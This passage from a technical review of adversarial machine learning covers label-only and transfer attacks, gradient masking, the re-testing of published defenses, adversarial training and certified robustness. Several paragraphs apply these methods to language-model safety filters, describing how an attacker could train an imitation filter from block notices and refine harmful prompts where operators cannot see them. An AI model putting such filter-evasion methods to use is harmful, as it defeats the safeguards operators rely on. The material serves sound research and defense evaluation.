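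Hiding the scores seems to raise the price of an untargeted attack about a hundredfold, from a few cents to a few dollars at Clarifai's rate. On the same type of network, Square Attack stayed within 0.05 on every image with a median of 11 queries, while HopSkipJumpAttack was still slightly above 0.05 after 1,000. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different test images. Targeted attacks remain more expensive, and 20,000 queries were not enough to bring the median change below 0.05.

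Label-only attacks probably need fewer queries now. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without measuring exactly how far the boundary lies in either. It tests both at one distance, chosen so that the label is likely to flip in one direction and not in the other. On six ImageNet networks, it clearly outperformed four leading label-only attacks.

One bit per query is therefore enough to attack an image classifier, and withholding scores only increases the number of queries needed. Label-only attacks also help to distinguish real from apparent robustness, because they don't rely on gradients that a defense may have spoiled. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested this on handwritten digits with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's confidence scores, had once appeared to stop gradient-based attacks almost completely. HopSkipJumpAttack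 broke it on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, and a standard white-box attack succeeded on 7.4%. This network's robustness did not depend on hiding its gradients, at least within this limit.

A safety filter's block notice gives an attacker the same single bit, but the rest of the method is harder to transfer. An attacker can mix two photographs in any proportion but can't do this with two prompts, so there is no obvious way to run a binary search between them. The attack also needs to start from an input that already gets past the filter. A harmless prompt does so easily, but moving it toward a harmful one means changing its meaning, whereas the image attacker can rely on the final picture still looking like the original.

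Label-only attacks are also easy to notice on services that screen for forbidden content. About half of the direction probes land on the side of the boundary where the classifier returns its original label, which is "forbidden" when the attacker is trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter. This helps explain the many flags that Debenedetti and colleagues counted.

### Building the example on another model

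An attacker can move most of the work, and most of the risk, to a model of their own. Papernot and colleagues called such a model a substitute. To train one for a service that returns only labels, they went through these steps:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit.
2. Query the service for their labels and train the substitute on the result.
3. For each image, make a shifted copy by moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the label that the service gave.
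4. Add the copies to the set, which doubles its size, and return to step 2.

The shifted copies concentrate the queries where the substitute's answers change fastest, so the substitute learns roughly where the service's class boundaries are. When the researchers replaced the copies with random noise, the substitute failed to learn.

With full access to the substitute, the attacker can compute gradients and make as many adversarial examples as they like. For the models hosted by Amazon and Google, the researchers trained substitutes with 800 queries and made 10,000 adversarial examples on each. The substitute doesn't have to be very accurate. The one whose adversarial examples fooled MetaMind's model most often recognized only 81% of ordinary digits, while MetaMind's model recognized 95%. A second substitute, whose training started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad,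 recognized 67%, and MetaMind's model still misclassified 79% of the adversarial examples made on it.

All these commercial results are for handwritten digits, and the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, six times what most of the ImageNet tests allow. Brendel and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet shown the method to work on more complex photographs. It had already done badly when the ZOO paper tested it in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

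Substitutes can also expose false robustness. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with a perturbation limit of 0.15, then attacked it with a limit of 0.3. Examples computed from the classifier's own gradients fooled it 10% of the time, while examples from the substitute fooled it 39% of the time. An attack that works better without the weights than with them is a sign that the gradients are misleading. When the researchers trained the classifier with a limit of 0.3 instead, both kinds of example failed almost completely at that limit.

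Much of the later research uses no queries and takes a ready-made network as the substitute. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 such attacks and ran them under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 16/255. Most of the attacks used ResNet-50 as the substitute. The table shows how often four untargeted attacks fooled ResNet-50 and four other networks, including a vision transformer (ViT), whose internal design is very different.

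| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

I-FGSM takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient, and its examples mostly exploit peculiarities of ResNet-50. MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running average of past gradients, which steadies the steps. VMI-FGSM also uses gradients at nearby points. OPS computes gradients over many randomly altered versions of the image, much as Athalye did with rotations of the guacamole cat. Running MI-FGSM on four substitute networks at once, instead of one, raised its success rate against the vision transformer from 14.5% to 32.2%.

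In the last column, even the weakest attacks "succeed" about 40% of the time against the adversarially trained network, probably because it misclassifies many of the unchanged images. OPS thus gained only about 20 percentage points over that baseline. The benchmark may also overstate how well all the attacks would work against a commercial service, which is unlikely to have been trained on the same public photographs as the attacker's substitute model.

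Targeted attacks transfer much less well. The best of those that modify the input image, L2T, made Inception v3 return the chosen label 79.4% of the time and the vision transformer 41.5%, but the adversarially trained network only 0.2%. Only OPS did better against the adversarially trained network, at 45.2%. That result needs confirmation, because OPS reached only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. In Wang and colleagues' own results, L2T averaged 56.6% and Everywhere Attack 41.3%, although they call Everywhere Attack the strongest of this group.

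The review also found that many papers had overstated their progress. Several newer attacks, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, turned out to be weaker than VMI-FGSM, which came before them. Some papers had compared methods that transform the image only with methods that don't, although the transforming kind is usually stronger, so that a mediocre newcomer could look like an advance. Other differences are easier to miss:

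- **Weights of the test networks.** A popular software library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, so the same attack can get different results on what looks like the same network.
- **File format.** Several papers tested adversarial examples as unrounded numbers. A real attacker usually has to save an image file, and rounding can undo part of the change.
- **Computation.** Many recent attacks compute several gradients per step where older ones compute one, and their papers often don't separate the effect of the extra work from that of the new idea.

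A low transfer rate in an old paper is weak evidence that a model is safe from transferred examples. Vision transformers seemed well protected from examples made on ResNet-50 when tested with I-FGSM, but the newer OPS attack fools them nine times out of ten.

Transfer is also a concern for language models because attackers can download open-weight models and use them as substitutes. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which jailbreaks optimized on one language model also worked on others, more readily when the models had similar architectures and represented words in similar ways. An attacker could also use a filter's block notices to train an imitation of the filter, as Papernot's group did with a digit classifier's labels. Each harmful example the filter caught would add to the record against the attacker's account, but the attacker could then refine prompts on the imitation, where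 the operator cannot see them.

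## Why defenses of image classifiers failed when attackers adapted

An attack on a defended classifier can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit, or because one exists and the attack didn't find it. Robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Since 2018, several groups have re-tested published defenses with adaptive attacks, which they designed against each defense. They found that much of the reported robustness was due to the original attacks failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

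### Three ways to lose a gradient

Most white-box tests use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the two steps of Athalye's guacamole attack. PGD fails when the gradient is useless, even if many adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of this problem, known as gradient masking, and a way around each.

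A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because some step in the defense jumps instead of changing smoothly. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Raising a pixel from 0.63 to 0.64 has no effect, because both round to 0.6. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD makes no progress. But the attacker can run the image through the real defense and compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. If that gradient points toward a brighter pixel, the attacker keeps raising the value until it reaches 0.65, which rounds to 0.7. This change of 0.02 is within a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031.

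Athalye and colleagues named the technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It needs a smooth function that behaves roughly like the step that blocks the gradient. A function that returns the image unchanged often works, because many defenses try to clean the image without changing it much. The attacker uses this substitute only to compute the gradient. When the researchers also used it to classify the image during the attack, the attack became far weaker or failed completely.

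Random gradients come from defenses that alter the image or the network by chance each time they classify something. Suppose that, under four random draws, raising one pixel changes the loss at rates of 5, −3, 4 and −2. An attacker who sees only the second draw moves the pixel the wrong way. The average is 1, so raising the pixel helps overall. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many draws at every step, as Athalye had done with rotations of the cat:

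gradient ≈ (1 / n) × sum of the gradients under n random draws

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur in defenses that run a long computation on the image before classifying it. The gradient of that computation is a product with one factor for each step, so it can become too small or too large for PGD to use. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 multiply to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

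Here the attacker can reformulate the problem to avoid the long computation. Defense-GAN, for example, uses an image generator that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a digit. The defense searches for the list whose picture is closest to the input, then classifies that picture instead. The attacker can look directly for a list whose picture resembles the original digit but gets a wrong label, without computing a gradient through the search. A perfect search would return that picture unchanged, so the classifier would still mislabel it.

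### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to the papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that reported white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. There were nine, and the researchers kept to the perturbation limits that each paper had set for itself. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients:

| Defense | What it does | Tested on | How the attack got past it | Accuracy left |
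|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | Approximation | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet | Approximation and averaging | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | CIFAR-10 | Averaging | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | Averaging | 0% |
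| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distance from similar ones | CIFAR-10 | Examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward ones that a generative model considers likely | CIFAR-10 | Approximation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | Handwritten digits | Approximation | 55% |

Defense-GAN resisted attack best because its search was imprecise and altered the attacker's pictures enough to stop them from working. The reformulated attack would have beaten a version with a perfect search. The researchers used approximation instead, which succeeded 45% of the time. Reformulation is therefore the least proven of the three techniques in this study.

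The designers of random resizing tested it against their own attacks, the strongest of which left the network with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed as "computationally impossible" an attack that averaged over many more of the defense's random choices. Athalye and colleagues used averaging to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an image as misclassified only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten.

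Thermometer encoding showed a warning sign before anyone broke it. Combined with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another network. Papernot and colleagues had seen the same warning sign in a digit classifier. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The designers had trained the network on examples from their own weak attack and never on examples from a strong one.

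The two defenses without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Neither did worse under the new attacks than its designers had reported.

### Checks on the attack

Symptoms like this one led Carlini, Athalye and colleagues to publish *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to checks that would have exposed the flaw in several published evaluations. Most of the checks test the attack rather than the defense, by looking for results that a competent attack could not produce.

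| What should hold | Why |
|---|---|
| A larger perturbation limit never lowers the success rate | Every change that fits the smaller limit also fits the larger one |
| With no limit, the attack succeeds on every image | The attacker could swap in a picture of something else |
| With an L-infinity limit of 0.5, accuracy is no better than guessing | Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the attacker can turn any image solid gray |
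| A black-box attack does not beat a white-box one | An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can |
| An attack with many steps beats one with a single step | The longer attack has every option the shorter one has, and more |
| Doubling the number of steps makes little difference | Otherwise the attack stopped before it had finished |
| Random noise does not find examples that the attack missed | A guided search should do better than guesswork |
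| The attack succeeds once the tester fixes the defense's randomness or removes its protective parts | An attack that fails on an unprotected network can't measure what the protection adds |

A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack on each image, not only on average. If a black-box attack fools the network on an image where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack missed an adversarial example.

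Carlini and colleagues warned against using the list to certify defenses. They expected some worthless defenses to pass every check, and noted that some of the strongest known defenses had not gone through all of them. Above all, they asked designers to stop defending their idea at some point and try as hard as they can to break it.

### Thirteen defenses whose designers had mostly tried

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences, aiming for a variety of ideas, and reported results for all of them. Most of the thirteen papers included an adaptive test, but at least three did not. The researchers got around every defense, though they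 did not reduce accuracy to zero in every case.

The table shows six of them on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit is about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | Idea | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many classifiers that each answer a yes-or-no question | 57% | Under 5% |
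| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net, without adversarial training | Drops pixels at random and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others before classifying it | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | Trains one detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

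For mixup inference, the network without the defense had 42.5% robust accuracy, so the blending added almost nothing.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for any of this. They broke ensemble diversity mostly by running PGD more thoroughly than its designers, who had stopped after ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three attempts per image, from different starting points, brought it to 7%. Switching to an attack that follows the decision boundary, as the Boundary Attack does, lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times on the remaining images lowered accuracy to zero.

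Other tests used attacks that maximized the wrong quantity. In the generative version of asymmetrical adversarial training, each class has a detector that scores the image, and the highest score decides the label. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. But raising every detector's score equally, including the correct one's, achieves this without changing the label, so even a perfect optimizer might fail to produce an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and maximized its lead over all the others.

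ME-Net applied BPDA, an attack from the 2018 study, to a defense that was also random. It restarted the attack several times but did not average the gradient over random draws within each step. Averaging over 40 draws accounts for the whole fall in accuracy from 35% to 15%. The thirteen papers often reused an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defense without rethinking it for their own.

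The published graph for the defense based on error-correcting codes contained an impossible result. It showed nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is enough to turn every image gray. The designers had noticed that accuracy fell as this limit grew, and took that as evidence against gradient masking. The high accuracy came from a numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code, and most of the robustness disappeared when Tramèr and colleagues removed that chain from the attack.

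### A standard set of attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A month later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning, and showed how much an automatic attack could still find. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are improved versions of PGD. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth is Square Attack.

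The improved PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the search has stalled.

One of the two versions also replaces the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's confidence score. That loss breaks down when a network's raw outputs are very large. Take raw outputs of 10 for the correct label and 8 and 4 for two others. If a defense multiplies them all by 100, every label stays the same, but the runner-up's confidence score falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and Hein use

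loss = −(correct label's output − highest other output) / (highest output − third-highest output)

In the example, this loss is −(10 − 8) / (10 − 4), or −1/3. Multiplying all the outputs by 100 gives −200 / 600, which is the same value. In tests on one of the networks, accuracy under the improved PGD was 89.5% with the usual loss and 0% with this one.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent defense papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from a test that had used 180 restarts. Accuracy was also lower than reported for all nine further defenses that used randomness. Some of the papers had overestimated robustness despite attempts to follow the 2019 guide. Croce and Hein attributed this to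 the tuning that a good test needed for each new defense.

AutoAttack's developers recommended it as the minimum test for a new defense, and the k-Winners-Take-All defense shows why it can't be the only one. On an adversarially trained version of that defense, AutoAttack lowered accuracy under attack from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues had built an attack specifically for this defense, and it lowered accuracy to 0.16%. Their attack averages over 20,000 random perturbations at each step to smooth out sudden jumps in the model's output.

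### A defense that improved under attack

In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed how easy it can be to break a published defense. He ran the designers' code for a defense published that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. The classifier got 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right. Under the designers' attack, accuracy on the images he tested rose to 100%.

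That rise was the warning sign. An attacker is always free to leave an image alone, so a working attack can't make a classifier more accurate than it was before. Something was making PGD climb in the wrong direction. In each round, PGD changes the image by

step = α × sign of the loss's gradient

where α is a small positive number, so that the loss goes up. Carlini put a minus sign in front, which tells the attack to lower the loss. This makes no sense against a normal classifier, but here accuracy fell to about 5%, half of what random guessing would achieve with ten classes.

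Carlini did not name the defense in the talk. The conference, the year and the fix all match Sabre, which Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke four times as its designers kept changing the code:

1. Sabre filters the image before classifying it. The filter was already smooth, but the test code applied BPDA to it anyway and so replaced a good gradient with a worse one. Without BPDA, accuracy fell to 0%.
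2. The designers added a rounding step with a supposedly smooth formula, whose slope had the wrong sign almost everywhere. This time BPDA was the right tool, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though against a network that Carlini had trained himself.
3. The next version rounded pixels to eight levels, which made the gradient zero and the robust accuracy an apparent 90%. Carlini skipped the rounding while building the adversarial examples and put it back for the final test. Accuracy was 0%.
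4. The last version had no rounding, and PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Reversing the step brought it down to 4%.

Carlini did not establish why the gradients in the last version pointed backward, but suggested that retraining might have caused it. The signs of trouble in the original paper were clearer. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD. On another task, accuracy was 92.66% at a perturbation limit of 0.5. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 guide and a screenshot of the paper and told it where to look, it identified both results as suspect.

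### Why the failures continued

Reviewers at a leading security conference had thus accepted results that a language model from 2023 could identify as impossible. Researchers already knew how to evaluate defenses correctly. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini wrote that they had become very good at this "if you try hard", but that undergraduates were still breaking newly published defenses.

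Part of the explanation is that an error in the attack used to test a defense makes the defense seem to work better. Most software errors make something stop working, but this kind gives the designer little reason to look for the cause. The designer also has to rule out every possible attack, while a critic needs only one that works to show that the defense fails.

Researchers can also follow evaluation guidance in name only. Sabre's designers wrote that it was about as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones, but they told Carlini they meant that AutoAttack did no better than PGD. AutoAttack is the same for every defense rather than adapted to each one, and Croce and Hein had presented it as a complement to adaptive attacks. Sabre's designers also compared it with ME-Net, although they knew that Tramèr and colleagues had broken ME-Net, and they did not try the attack that broke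 it.

Outside checks are also scarce. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about ten papers proposed a defense for every one that re-tested existing defenses. Re-testing is slow when the code is missing. For the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as evaluating them. Researchers also get little credit for this work, since the field does not usually regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution.

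### Ensemble everything everywhere

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defense from August 2024, looked more promising than most. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to them, and classifies the stack. It also makes a prediction at each of several layers inside the network, on the theory that an attack that fools the last layer may not fool the earlier ones. To combine these predictions, a rule called CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers.

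The defense's designers had tested it with AutoAttack, and they also had visual evidence suggesting that its gradients were sound. When they let an attack change a blank image without limit to make the network classify it as a cat, the result had features that people recognize as a cat's. Earlier networks with real robustness had shown the same property.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the original attack on a network they had modified so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defense were weak evidence of robustness.

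They then combined known techniques into a stronger attack. The table shows accuracy at a limit of 8/255 on 100 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
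| Also averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while building the adversarial examples and restoring it for the final test, much as Carlini had done with Sabre's rounding. If CrossMax had provided real protection, examples built without it should have failed once it was restored. Each figure is uncertain by a few percentage points because the test used only 100 images, but the fall from 62% to 11% is much larger than that. The images the network produces may still be useful for understanding it, but they were poor evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had already seen interpretable gradients in ME-Net's network, which was only slightly robust.

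An earlier version of the re-evaluation also had a bug. Its attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's changes against the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's two designers, found the error. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the originals. Overstated attacks are less common in this literature than overstated defenses, but researchers who test a defense also hope for a particular result.

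### Handing the work to AI agents

If re-testing a defense mostly means applying known techniques with enough care, a machine might be able to do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this. An agent receives a defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, and must return altered images that the defense misclassifies. The agent succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its level without an attack, an easier standard than human critics usually set themselves.

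The collection also indicates how hard published defenses are to check. The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and chose 211 varied defenses with public code. They got the code to run for only 46 of those papers, which yielded 51 implementations. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to read.

Their agent worked in four stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tried on the real code, succeeded on fewer defenses at each stage. It got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form, made 22 of them yield a gradient, took a useful single step on 13, and completed a full attack on 11, or 21%. It broke 13 of the 24 course exercises, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. The agent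 never found the remedy when a defense had masked gradients that still looked usable.

These scores date from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now. Many of the agents' failures came from old, untidy code, which is more a software engineering problem than an attack design problem. An agent that overcame it could re-test each new defense for a few dollars, since a run at the time cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

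Nobody can yet score attacks on language models as cleanly as attacks on image classifiers. In his talk, Carlini said that he could tell within two days whether an image defense works, and that he doubted anyone could do so for a language model defense. He said text might be easier to defend, since an attacker has far fewer inputs to choose from. But because "harmful" has no formal definition, automated attacks have to optimize a proxy, such as the probability that the model starts its answer in a compliant way. A proxy can fail, as the designers' loss did with asymmetrical adversarial training, and the attack then misses a prompt that would have worked.

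Some of the 2019 checks also apply to language models. An attacker who may send more prompts should never do worse than one who may send fewer, and access to the weights should never make an attack less successful. The check that an attack with unlimited changes always succeeds does not apply, because no prompt is certain to draw a harmful answer from a language model, and a model that refuses everything would defeat any attack. When an unlimited attack on a language model fails, the tester still has to find out whether the defense was strong or the attack was weak.

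## Defenses that held for images, and their counterparts for text

When Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defenses in 2018, only two kept their reported robustness, and both were forms of adversarial training. A year later, randomized smoothing offered a mathematical proof of robustness that holds whatever method the attacker uses. Both approaches protect only against changes of a kind and size that the designer fixed in advance, so they are hard to adapt to language models, whose attackers can type anything.

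### Training against the worst allowed change

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a network's average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead counted each image at the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation limit:

minimize over weights: average over images of [maximum over allowed changes of loss(weights, image + change, correct label)]

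Suppose one set of weights gives a loss of 0.1 on an image and 2.0 on its worst allowed variation, while another gives 0.3 and 0.6. The first set is better under the objective of ordinary training, and the second is better under that of adversarial training.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the researchers approximated it with PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, each training step went as follows:

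1. Take a batch of images and move each to a random point within the limit.
2. Take seven PGD steps of 2/255 that raise the current network's loss.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images, keeping their original labels.

Each time an image comes up in training, the attack starts afresh against the network's updated weights, which keeps the network from memorizing a fixed set of adversarial examples. The strength of the attack also matters. When the researchers replaced PGD with a single large step, the network learned to handle the narrow range of examples this step produced and had no robustness against PGD.

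This procedure could fail in two ways. First, lowering the loss at one attacked point might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem rules this out for smooth functions when the maximum is found exactly. Real networks meet neither condition, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in practice. Second, PGD might miss much worse changes to an image. To check, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss. A far worse change could still exist, but gradient methods seemed unlikely to find it.

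The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack in the paper. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, lists its accuracy under attack as 44.04%, so years of better attacks have lowered it by less than two percentage points.

The same group's claims held up less well outside the chosen limit. They reported that their digit network kept good accuracy under L2 changes as large as 4.5, but Square Attack later broke it at 2.5.

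### The best results so far, and what they cost

In April 2026, RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 classifier for perturbations of up to 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack with BPDA lowers that to 73.10%. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites such attacks so that designers don't just fit their defenses to AutoAttack.

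Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier to sort CIFAR-10's thumbnails into ten classes. They used a ten-step attack in training, which made each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they added 300 million synthetic ones from image generators and trained on 500 million samples in all. This took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Training Llama 7B, a language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10²² by the rule of thumb the paper applies to language models, so the classifier needed at least a fortieth as much computation.

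To find out whether more computation would solve the problem, the researchers trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted formulas to the results. The previous record holder was too large for the computation used to train it, and a network less than a third of its size scored about one point higher with the same amount of computation. But the formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times what the best network used. An extrapolation that long can't be precise, but scale alone would be impractical unless the estimate were too high by a very large factor.

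The 90% ceiling seems to come partly from the perturbation limit. Three members of the team that trained the best network, along with GPT-4, reviewed the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong. They judged 727 invalid because the pictures no longer clearly showed their labeled class. Of the invalid images, 39% looked like an object of another class after the attack, and most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network. If people classified all the valid images correctly, they would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The panel was small and its human members had a stake in the outcome, but their judgments suggest that a perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change what a small image shows.

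Robust networks also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The ten most robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 averaged 93.65% accuracy on ordinary images, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5%, so the robust networks made more than twelve times as many errors. Differences in design explain part of this gap, but all the robust networks in that category still trailed ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by an average of 7.6 points. On ImageNet, the ten most robust trailed the best ordinary network by 13 points. In a safety filter, errors of this kind would mean blocking harmless requests or missing harmful ones, even without an attack.

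### A guarantee from noisy votes

However many attacks a network survives, another might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given limit can alter the classifier's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get one for any classifier. They add random noise to many copies of the image, classify each copy and return the most frequent label. If the top label has probability p₁ under this noise, the runner-up has p₂, and σ is the strength of the noise, the label cannot change within an L2 distance of

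R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Take noise of 0.5, with "cat" winning 90% of the votes and "dog" 10%:

R = (0.5 / 2) × [1.28 − (−1.28)] = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

The proof asks how an attacker's small shift could change the vote. The shifted image and its noise overlap heavily with the original image and its noise, so most of the noisy copies that said "cat" before are still likely to turn up. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. Even then, "cat" keeps a share of at least

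Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − shift / σ)

After a shift of 0.3, the guaranteed share for "cat" is Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%. At a shift of 0.64, it falls to 50%, and "cat" may lose its majority. The argument holds for a network of any size or design.

The probabilities are estimates. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify an image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per image. The table shows how many test images their classifiers classified correctly and certified at each distance.

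| L2 distance | Correct and certified | Correct on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These distances are small. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. An L2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly over all of them, changes each by a third of one brightness level out of 255. Changing every number by 4/255, the limit RobustBench uses for ImageNet, gives an L2 distance of about 6, twice the largest distance in the table.

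The certificate also leaves out every other kind of change, such as rotation. Cohen and colleagues proved that this gap can't be closed using the vote shares alone, because any change beyond R would fool some network with the same shares. A certificate doesn't show that the label is correct, either, since a cat that the classifier calls a dog can have a certified radius too. A deployed classifier usually takes only a few hundred votes, so it has to abstain when they are close, and an attacker can cause a close vote with changes slightly smaller than R. A safety filter that abstained would still have to block the request or let it through.

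Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe attacks as upper bounds on a classifier's robustness and certificates as lower bounds. The gap between the two remains wide for images, and they expect it to be wider for language models, because the models are larger and the space of possible texts is more complex. The missing perturbation limit is a more basic obstacle to certification, since without one there is no set of changes for a proof to cover.

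### Random changes to a prompt

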